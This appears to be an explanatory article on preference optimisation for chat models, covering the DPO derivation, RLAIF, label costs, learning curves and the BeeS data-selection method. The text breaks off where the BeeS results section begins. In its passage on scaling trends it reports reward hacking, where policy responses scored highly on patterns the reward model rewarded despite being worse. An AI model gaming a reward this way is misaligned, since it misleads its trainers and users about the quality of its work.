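# Data-efficient preference optimisation for chat language models, compared with DPO and RLAIF

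## How preference data trains a chat model

Preference optimisation comes late in the training of a chat model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions. A person or another language model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers of that kind. These comparisons adjust qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether an answer is helpful or how it handles a dangerous request.

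Comparisons are costly to collect, and developers of current chat models use hundreds of thousands of them. Data-efficient preference optimisation is the search for methods that reach the same quality with fewer. Researchers usually measure the saving against one of two established methods: direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training loss that works straight from a dataset of comparisons, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. Both grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and all three use the same few pieces of mathematics.

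### From imitation to comparison

Before training on comparisons, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It is given prompts with good responses and trained to assign those responses a higher probability, word by word. Somebody has to write these examples, and they don't show how a good answer differs from one that is almost good. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, a rater who could not write a good summary of a long legal dispute may still be able to tell which of two summaries is better.

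The record of such a judgement is a preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. It shows which response won and nothing about the size of the win. To get a training signal out of it, one needs some account of how choices arise, and nearly everyone in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference between two rewards:

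P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

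Real preferences do not always fit a single reward function. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people's choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Raters also disagree with one another, and the preference pairs alone do not show what kinds of rater produced them. Training a single reward function treats this honest disagreement as noise.

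RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. The first trains a reward model by minimising −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the pairs. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The second step trains the policy, which is the chat model treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards high-scoring responses.

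Without a brake this goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, and a policy that chases the score soon leaves that territory. RLHF therefore maximises the reward minus a penalty, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model and is zero when the two are identical. A larger β penalises this movement more heavily.

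### Deriving the DPO loss

PPO is awkward to run because it needs several models at once and the policy has to generate fresh text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to optimise the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and their argument takes only a few lines of algebra.

Begin with some fixed reward function r and look for the best possible policy under the penalised objective. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

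πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of πᵣ, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between π and πᵣ, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence affects the minimisation, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals πᵣ. So πᵣ is the optimal policy. A smaller β increases the effect of reward differences. A reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies a response's odds against a rival by e², or about 7.4, at β = 0.1, but only by about 1.2 at β = 1.

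As a recipe this is useless, because nobody can sum over every possible response to find Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues instead ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward: β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the reference model's. The second term is the unwieldy one, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and drops out. What remains is the probability of a human choice, written entirely in terms of the policy. Put the policy in training, π, in the place of πᵣ, look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

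−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

The expression inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, as in any other classification problem. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by present standards, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions. Later losses such as SimPO and KTO change parts of this formula. SimPO drops the reference model, and KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad.

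RLHF applies the penalty at every update, but Raheja and Pochhi observe that in DPO it holds only at the optimum the derivation assumes, and nothing enforces it before training reaches that point. They give this as the reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO, which matters when training on few pairs.

### One pair in numbers

In this example, β = 0.1 and training has already had some effect on the pair. The log-ratio of the chosen response is +2, so the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The log-ratio of the rejected response is −3, so the policy gives it about a twentieth of its probability under the reference model. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, with a margin of 0.5. The model's predicted probability that the chosen response wins is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. The second row of the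 table below shows this pair, and the other rows show the same pair in different states.

| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The first row is the start of training, when policy and reference model are identical and every pair has a loss of 0.69. The last column comes from the gradient. A step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

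β · σ(−margin) · ( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) )

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Each step thus pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with equal force. The force depends on the weight σ(−margin), which is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order (third row) and shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 3 it is below 0.05. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to training, whatever it cost to label. Rafailov and colleagues also tried the update without the weight and found that the model could degenerate.

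The fourth row has the same loss as the second, but both responses have become less probable than they were at the start. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which can widen while both fall. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which no one has judged. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Raheja and Pochhi connect it with the limits of a fixed dataset.

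### Feedback from a language model

The derivation does not depend on who picks the preferred response. The idea of having a language model pick it predates DPO.

RLAIF goes back to December 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described a method developed at the AI company Anthropic. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels or more. For judgements of harmfulness, Bai and colleagues replaced all of these with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to elicit harmful content, then criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating this several times. SFT on the final versions produced the starting model for the second stage. This model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose between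 them in a multiple-choice question that included a principle. Bai and colleagues combined these AI labels with human labels for helpfulness to train one reward model, which they then used to train the chat model by reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm. But people still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, and the experiment combined AI labels with the rewriting stage, so it did not show how AI labels alone compare with human ones.

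Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested that at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The judge, the model that compares responses, was the large version of PaLM 2, and the policy was the smallest version. The judge received two responses numbered 1 and 2, and the researchers used the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as its next word to produce a graded label, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Because judges can favour a response for its position, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The labels trained a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

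Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, and preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. RLAIF did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its responses rated harmless against 76% for RLHF. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Both reward models were trained on the same full sets of pairs, with only the labels changed, so this form of RLAIF reduces the cost of each comparison without reducing the number of comparisons.

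The same team also tried direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and then rescaled. This avoids a known weakness of reward models, which are trained on the initial policy's responses and become less accurate as the policy changes. With the small PaLM 2 as judge, raters preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. The drawback is that the judge has to process every response the policy generates during training.

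In a third form, the judge labels pairs during training and the model is updated with the DPO loss. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, sampled two responses to each prompt from the current policy, had a larger model choose between them, and applied the DPO loss with β = 0.1. Raters who saw summaries from four models side by side picked this one 58% of the time; they picked ordinary DPO, RLAIF with a reward model and RLHF 7% of the time or less each, and the rest were ties. The gap between the online version and ordinary DPO is hard to interpret because the two runs differed in several ways. Ordinary DPO learned from a fixed set of human labels on other models' responses, while the online version learned from a constant supply of new AI labels on its own responses. The online version overtook ordinary DPO in automatic evaluation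 after about 4,000 steps, by which point the judge had compared roughly half a million pairs, at 128 per step.

DPO is a loss and RLAIF is essentially a source of labels, so they are therefore not direct alternatives, as their names suggest. RLAIF has reinforcement learning in its name because that was the usual training method at the time. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) makes the separation systematic by treating producing the responses, judging them and turning the judgements into a training signal as distinct stages, with a choice to make at each. The next table covers the second and third stages.

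| Who judges | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Judge's score used directly as the reward | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | RLHF | Impractical: people would have to score responses throughout training | DPO as Rafailov and colleagues proposed it |
| A language model | RLAIF, as in Lee and colleagues; partly Bai and colleagues, who kept human labels for helpfulness | Direct RLAIF | DPO on UltraFeedback; online AI feedback, as in Guo and colleagues |

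Much of the research in this field relies on UltraFeedback, the public dataset in the bottom right-hand cell. It has about 64,000 prompts from various sources, and its labels come from OpenAI's GPT-4. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes how the usual DPO version is built. Each prompt has four scored responses. The one with the highest overall score becomes the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected response. Anyone who runs DPO on UltraFeedback is therefore already training on AI feedback, and a gain over "DPO" on this dataset is not evidence about human labels. The number of pairs can also be a poor measure of the amount of judging, since these 64,000 pairs required some 256,000 scored responses.

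*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that an AI judge used in place of people serves as a proxy for the probability that a human would prefer one response to the other, and that any bias in the proxy can carry over into what the policy learns. Song's survey lists known biases towards longer responses, the first response shown and text from the judge's own model family. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not average out these biases.

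### Offline and on-policy data

The remaining choice in Song's scheme is where the responses come from. In UltraFeedback, a pool of other models wrote them, and the set stays the same throughout training. Guo and colleagues distinguish two properties that usually occur together. Feedback is offline if the labels exist before training starts, and online if a judge supplies them during training. Data are off-policy if another model wrote the responses, and on-policy if they come from the model being trained. DPO on a public dataset is both offline and off-policy. Many developers take a middle course by sampling responses once from their own SFT model, having a judge label them, and training on the fixed result. These data are on-policy at the first step and become less so with each update, as the model being trained diverges from the SFT model that wrote them.

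The DPO loss acts only on the responses in the dataset, which may differ from those the policy would write. Lowering the probability of a bad answer that the policy would never have written does little for its users. Rafailov and colleagues were aware of this mismatch, and when the SFT model behind a dataset was not available, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses so that it would at least start close to the data.

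Raheja and Pochhi restate a theorem that a method such as DPO, which trains on fixed data, is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if the dataset covers the responses of every candidate policy. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the optimal policy's responses, because it generates the rest itself. If a fixed dataset contains neither a good response nor anything like it, that response produces no gradient. No real dataset covers every candidate policy, so the theorem explains why offline training can fall short, but it doesn't predict by how much.

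That requires experiments, which are easy to confound. The on-policy study of UltraFeedback cited above avoided confounding the source of the responses with the choice of judge. It sampled two new responses to each of the dataset's prompts from the current policy and had a small ranking model called PairRM choose between them. It then used PairRM to relabel the original pairs, which GPT-4 had judged. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) similarly samples several responses to each prompt from the policy, scores them with a strong reward model, and uses the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training chat models, adding responses from the SFT model to a set written by other models improved the average result of DPO.

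On-policy data require work that the number of pairs does not reflect. The policy must generate the responses, the judge must evaluate them, and the finished set suits one model. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 team applied the Tulu 3 recipe by sampling responses from development versions of both its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models and building a separate dataset for each. An off-policy set like UltraFeedback takes less work because anybody can reuse it. Iterative DPO falls between the two, alternating rounds of ordinary DPO with rounds of fresh sampling and labelling.

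### How many pairs current models use

Developers still use DPO to train new chat models, on datasets much larger than UltraFeedback. The preference mixture for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, from late 2024, has about 272,000 pairs. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models with up to 70 billion parameters, reports over 200,000. Its developers took public preference collections, rewrote the prompts, had their own model respond, and then had a leading language model criticise the responses and supply preferred versions. After testing different settings, they chose β = 0.1, the value in the worked example. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model family trained with SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Its developers also built a separate preference dataset for each of their two models.

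The most informative case is Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have released their data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the model's DPO data into 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT judge, 10,000 pairs of longer conversations, and 125,000 pairs made without judging individual responses. In the last group, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote every chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected response, on the assumption that the larger model would usually do better. A dataset of 260,000 pairs can therefore require only about half as many judgements. Researchers now also use this dataset to test new methods. *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of a modified DPO loss, trains on the roughly 209,000 pairs that are short, in English and limited to a single exchange.

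*Olmo 3* (2025) also reports that, when the amount of preference data was varied, performance peaked at different amounts for different kinds of task. Training on the full dataset is therefore not always the strongest baseline, and a method that beats it with fewer pairs may do so partly because it stops training earlier.

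## What counts as needing less data

When a team reports that its method matches DPO with a tenth of the data, it may have trained on a tenth of the preference pairs, paid people for a tenth of the labels, or replaced the human labellers with a language model. These savings differ in size and benefit different people.

### Six quantities and who pays for them

Every comparison starts from a prompt. Developers can often take prompts from public collections or from their own users' conversations, but in a specialised field someone may have to write them. A model then generates the responses, which takes computing time.

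Human labels are usually the most expensive item. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a price of $0.67 per human comparison, which Lee and colleagues had paid at Google, and puts a GPT-4o comparison at $0.0011, about 600 times less. The maker of a public dataset has already paid for its labels. Each call to a model judge is cheap, but the total can add up. For *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt on four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, so each training pair required sixteen ratings.

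Papers most often report the number of pairs trained on, which determines the computing bill for training. That bill can be the smallest cost. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on its roughly 270,000 pairs took ten hours on eight H100 processors, or $240 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Human labels for the same number of pairs would cost about $180,000 at $0.67 each.

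The last quantity is easy to miss because many methods score or filter pairs with an existing reward model, which learned from comparisons that somebody else collected. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, measured how much such earlier comparisons can help. They trained reward models on 15 million pairs built from users' votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and then continued training on ordinary preference datasets. One of their tests measured how often a reward model prefers correct computer code. Without the StackExchange stage, their largest model scored 60.8 after training on a dataset of 7,000 comparisons and 67.3 after training on a different one of 100,000. With that stage, it scored 69.3 after training on the same 7,000. A count of only the new labels would make 7,000 comparisons look more effective than 100,000, because it would omit the 15 million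 StackExchange pairs. Code showed one of the largest gains, and the benefit shrank as the new dataset grew, from 8.6 points with 7,000 comparisons to 2.9 with 100,000 and 1.3 with 800,000.

### A ledger for three projects

The table below uses invented numbers. Each project starts with 50,000 prompts and generates two responses per prompt. A human label costs $0.50, and an automatic score or judgement costs $0.001.

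| Project | Human labels | Automatic scores or judgements | Pairs trained on | Borrowed comparisons | Labelling and scoring bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | $25,000 |
| Train on 10% of a labelled set | 50,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 | $25,100 |
| Label only 10% of a pool | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 | $2,600 |
| Label nothing, call a judge | 0 | 100,000 | 50,000 | Unknown | $100 |

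The project that trains on 10% of a labelled set first has people label the whole set, then scores all the responses with an existing reward model and keeps 5,000 pairs. This cuts training time by 90%, but it requires as many labels as ordinary DPO, plus the reward model's scores. If the team downloaded the dataset, it paid for no labels, but a team running ordinary DPO on the same dataset wouldn't pay for any either. The shorter training time is still useful to someone who wants to train many times on the same data. BeeS, a method for choosing subsets of existing preference datasets, offers this kind of saving.

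The project that labels only 10% of a pool chooses its pairs before anyone has judged them, for example by finding cases where the policy's probabilities show uncertainty. This reduces the human labelling bill by 90%, which is also the aim of ActiveUltraFeedback. Choosing the pairs takes computing time that the bill above barely reflects. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with one such method, each round of selection, labelling and training took about 20 times as long as with randomly chosen pairs.

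The project that calls a judge spends almost nothing, but it trains on as many pairs as ordinary DPO and inherits the judge's biases. The 100,000 judgements come from showing the judge each pair in both orders. The team would also want some human labels to check the judge, which the ledger doesn't include.

The differences are clearer in a new field with no labelled data. To repeat the work there, the first project listed after ordinary DPO in the table would need 50,000 new human labels, and the next would need 5,000. The project with the judge would need none, provided the judge is competent in that field.

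### Labels needed to reach a target

Even when everyone counts the same thing, there are two ways to compare methods. One fixes the budget and compares scores. The other fixes a target score τ and asks how many labels each method needs to reach it:

N(τ) = the smallest number of labels at which the method's average score reaches τ

The second definition of data efficiency matches the ordinary meaning of "needing less data" and is the better one. The saving over DPO is the ratio of the two methods' values of N(τ). Google DeepMind reported a ratio of this type, a tenfold saving in labels, for a method that updates the model while labels arrive.

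The two comparisons can favour different methods, as these invented win rates show.

| Labels | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42% | 35% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 54% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 57% | 60% |
| 40,000 | 57% | 63% |

A claim about data efficiency has to include the target win rate, because the method that needs fewer labels can change with the target. To reach 50%, method A needs 2,500 labels and method B needs more than 5,000. To reach 60%, method B needs 20,000 labels, and method A never reaches that rate. With a budget of 20,000 labels, method B's win rate is three points higher.

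Flat curves can also exaggerate a saving. Suppose method C reaches 57% with 4,000 labels. Method A had already reached 57% with 20,000, so the saving is at most fivefold, but comparing method C with method A's run on 40,000 labels would make it look tenfold. Near the top of method A's curve, the win rates at 10,000 and 20,000 labels differ by only one point, so an error of one point can double or halve the estimated saving. To estimate N(τ), researchers have to train the baseline on several amounts of data, but many report results only for the full dataset.

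Raghavendra and colleagues trained on totals of 100 to 20,000 examples and varied the split between SFT examples and preference pairs. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT, so changing the split alone cut the data needed by a factor of four. In this experiment they assumed that an SFT example and a preference pair cost the same. That is roughly fair for human work, where they estimate that an SFT example costs one to two times as much as a preference pair.

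### Measured learning curves

Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, measured a learning curve for DPO. They combined three public datasets and trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on random samples of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the 67,248 training pairs, using three random seeds for each size. A judge compared each trained model with the original on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test conversations. The trained model's lead, its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, generally grew with more data, but it dipped at 60% and seemed to level off towards the end. The lead peaked at 19 points and averaged 15 over the five sizes, so samples much smaller than the full set produced a good part of the gain.

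The dip may well be noise, since there were only 80 conversations and one of the three runs differed from the other two in the middle of the range. The smallest sample also had more than 13,000 pairs, so the experiment didn't cover the early part of the curve, where a data-efficient method would need to show an advantage.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found a much clearer plateau for RLHF. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on more than 200,000 prompts. Its scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly and then almost stopped rising, while its reward from the reward model kept climbing. The extra prompts came with no new human labels, so this plateau doesn't show that more comparisons would be useless. When Hou and colleagues instead gave a reward model more training data on mathematics problems, it kept getting better at picking the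 best of several solutions. New problems helped more than additional solutions to the same problems.

The Tulu 3 team saw something similar with DPO. Average scores rose with the number of different prompts, but stayed about the same when the team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing the same responses in more ways.

Later research confirmed the plateau in policy training and partly explained it. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added five million prompts to an original one million and saw no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's response above a reference answer. The researchers read these responses and found that many were worse than the reference answers, but had scored highly because they contained patterns that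 the reward model happened to reward, a problem known as reward hacking. They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards and moved coding and mathematics to the start of training. Together, these changes raised the overall test score by 1.1 points over training on the original prompts.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the curve. They treat preference training as picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the best of 10 lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses, so it cannot support a larger gain than picking the best of 2M. This leads to a gain that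 grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where K is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and the reference model. More comparisons help only if the policy may also move further from the reference model, and moving further helps only if there are enough comparisons to guide it.

Aouad and colleagues tested how response quality depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons and had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The square root of log M closely fitted the quality of the chosen responses, though log M fitted nearly as well. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted badly. If quality follows the square root of log M, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about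 10,000.

That figure is encouraging for anyone with a small label budget, but the experiment involved no human labels or policy training. It also used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the largest dataset covered only 1,000 prompts. The curve could be different for a dataset with one pair per prompt.

Where a curve flattens also depends on the test. When Wang and colleagues used their largest reward model to choose among 256 responses, results on AlpacaEval were best after 600,000 training pairs, but results on Arena-Hard kept improving up to 10 million. On both benchmarks, a language model judges chat responses. Arena-Hard's judge is told to value conciseness, and the reward model favoured shorter responses as its training went on. Some tasks show no plateau yet. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes models that predict which of two chatbots people will prefer on a given prompt and were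 still improving at 1.5 million human comparisons.

*Olmo 3* treats the size of the preference dataset as a setting to tune, like the learning rate, and keeps whichever size gives the best test results. This saves training time but doesn't reduce the number of responses or labels needed, because the largest dataset must be built before it can be compared with smaller ones.

### Why a small set can be enough

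The most common explanation is that the pretrained model already has most of the abilities involved, and preference training only makes some of its existing behaviours more likely. Oh and colleagues use this to explain why randomly chosen pairs did about as well as actively selected ones at the same label budget. Hou and colleagues found that the average gain from RLHF on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter one. That fits the explanation, but the reward model stayed the same size throughout, so it may have been too weak to improve the larger policy.

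The dataset can be very small if the target is narrow. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), a study of how to adapt models to conflicting individual preferences, used about 1,000 examples from each dataset. Adding more examples from the same source did not noticeably improve the results, and using fewer made them worse.

Large datasets also contain pairs that contribute little. Some are redundant, like the extra UltraFeedback pairs in the Tulu 3 experiment. Others have wrong labels or labels that raters would disagree on. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) attributes this problem to annotators' subjectivity. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a mixture of public preference data, selected partly by reward scores, outperformed larger individual datasets. Since the mixture drew on several datasets, its variety may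 have helped as much as the removal of bad pairs.

Wrong labels do not always do much damage. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and quality still grew in much the same way. But the noise mostly reverses labels on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm. Raters who consistently prefer confident but false answers would be a more serious problem.

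### When it is not enough

Raghavendra and colleagues found that with fewer than about 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on SFT worked best. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to write sonnets with even less data. DPO on 65 or 97 pairs improved the model's score by less than 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, and DPO on 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts did not improve it.

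A new domain may require behaviour that the model rarely produces, and comparisons are a poor way to introduce it. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO to a pretrained model without SFT, the model learned little about solving mathematics problems step by step, even from 10,000 pairs. Using under a tenth of the budget for SFT before DPO raised results on mathematics by 15 to 20%. Training can also damage abilities that the data don't cover. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the predecessor of Tulu 3, reports a significant drop in multilingual question answering after DPO on mostly English data.

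A small random set of preference pairs can miss rare kinds of prompt entirely. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks about a drug overdose. A random set of 50,000 pairs will contain about 50 such prompts, but a random set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. An average win rate over a few hundred test prompts is unlikely to reveal this omission.

Minority preferences suffer in a similar way, because a model learns the most common pattern first. Wang and colleagues divided their validation pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. People chose the longer one more often. Early in training, the reward model predicted their choices correctly in 82% of the pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of the other pairs. Accuracy on the first group then barely changed, and most of the remaining millions of comparisons went into slowly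 improving accuracy on the second.

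## Choosing a small subset of an existing preference dataset

UltraFeedback has about 60,000 labelled preference pairs, but developers don't have to train on all of them. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) proposed BeeS, a method for choosing a tenth of such a dataset, and found that training on this tenth usually produced better chat models than training on the whole. Other researchers also report gains from keeping different pairs, in some cases roughly the opposite ones.

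### How BeeS scores a pair

BeeS looks for pairs where two separate sources indicate that the chosen response is better. One source is an existing reward model, which scores both responses. The difference between the scores is the external margin. Deng and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, the best of its size on a public test of reward models.

The other source is a small language model trained on a small part of the dataset. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. Then, for every pair in the dataset, they measured how much more this training had raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. This difference is the implicit margin from the DPO derivation, without the factor β. Margins from a 1-billion-parameter model were similar, so an even smaller model can be used.

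The two margins have different scales, so BeeS converts each margin m to a number between 0 and 1:

p = ( clip(m, L, U) − L ) / (U − L)

Here clip(m, L, U) raises anything below L to L and lowers anything above U to U. Deng and colleagues set L to −2 and put U near the top of the observed margins, where only a few dozen pairs lie beyond it. They read p as the probability that the label is right, judging by that source alone. For two sources, the combined probability is

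P = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

which is Bayes' rule for two independent witnesses when nothing is known beforehand. BeeS then keeps the pairs with the highest P, up to whatever number the user wants.

Suppose U is 8 for both sources. The reward model gives a pair a large margin of 7, so p₁ = 0.9, but the small model gives it a margin of −1, so p₂ = 0.1. The combined probability P is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. Another pair has a moderate margin of 4 from both sources, so each p is 0.6 and P is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. The second pair ranks higher, although the first would rank well ahead on the reward model's margin alone. If the small model's margin for the first pair had been −2 or lower, p₂ and P would both have been zero, and a margin that low from the reward model would also have made P zero.

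The value p is also only loosely a probability. A margin of 0 means that the source favours neither response, so p should be 0.5, but with these bounds it is 0.2 and counts against the pair. Deng and colleagues chose the linear conversion because estimating true probabilities would require labels known to be correct. The formula also assumes that the sources make independent errors. On UltraFeedback the external and implicit margins were only weakly correlated, which they took as a reason to combine them. But weak correlation is also a bad sign, because two good measures of the same quality would agree, so at least one of these must be fairly poor.

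### The argument from noisy labels

Deng and colleagues give a theoretical argument for preferring large margins. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that each label comes from the true reward difference plus a random error. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such labels has weights closer to zero than the true ones, an effect they call parameter shrinkage.

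For example, if two responses differ in reward by 2, the better one should win 88% of the time. If the error adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, the difference that determines the label is either 4, for a 98% chance of winning, or 0, for a 50% chance. The average win rate is 74%, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 1.05. The errors average to zero, but they nearly halve the estimated difference because the logistic function flattens towards the top, so an upward error raises the win rate less than a downward error lowers it.

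Keeping only the pairs with large observed margins makes the fitted weights too large, which can offset the shrinkage. Few of these pairs have reversed labels, and their errors tend to be positive because a positive error helps make the observed margin large.

The argument assumes that the errors are random and small compared with the true differences. If a reward model consistently overrates a confident tone, the pairs with the largest margins will include its worst mistakes. The argument also doesn't show that the inflation equals the shrinkage. When the selected pairs contain no contradictions, the weights can grow without limit unless early stopping or another constraint prevents it.

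Deng and colleagues' claim that all this proves data selection is necessary seems too strong. The optimal policy in the DPO derivation depends on the reward divided by β. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a team could undo a uniform shrinkage of rewards by lowering β, without discarding any pairs. Experiments are needed to test whether selection does more than that.

### Results with a tenth of the pairs

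The main test used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts this for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Deng and colleagues trained each model once on all of the roughly 60,000 pairs and once on the 6,000 that BeeS ranked highest. The rows marked "Instruct model's responses" and "own responses" use a version of UltraFeedback in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses and a small ranking model judged them.

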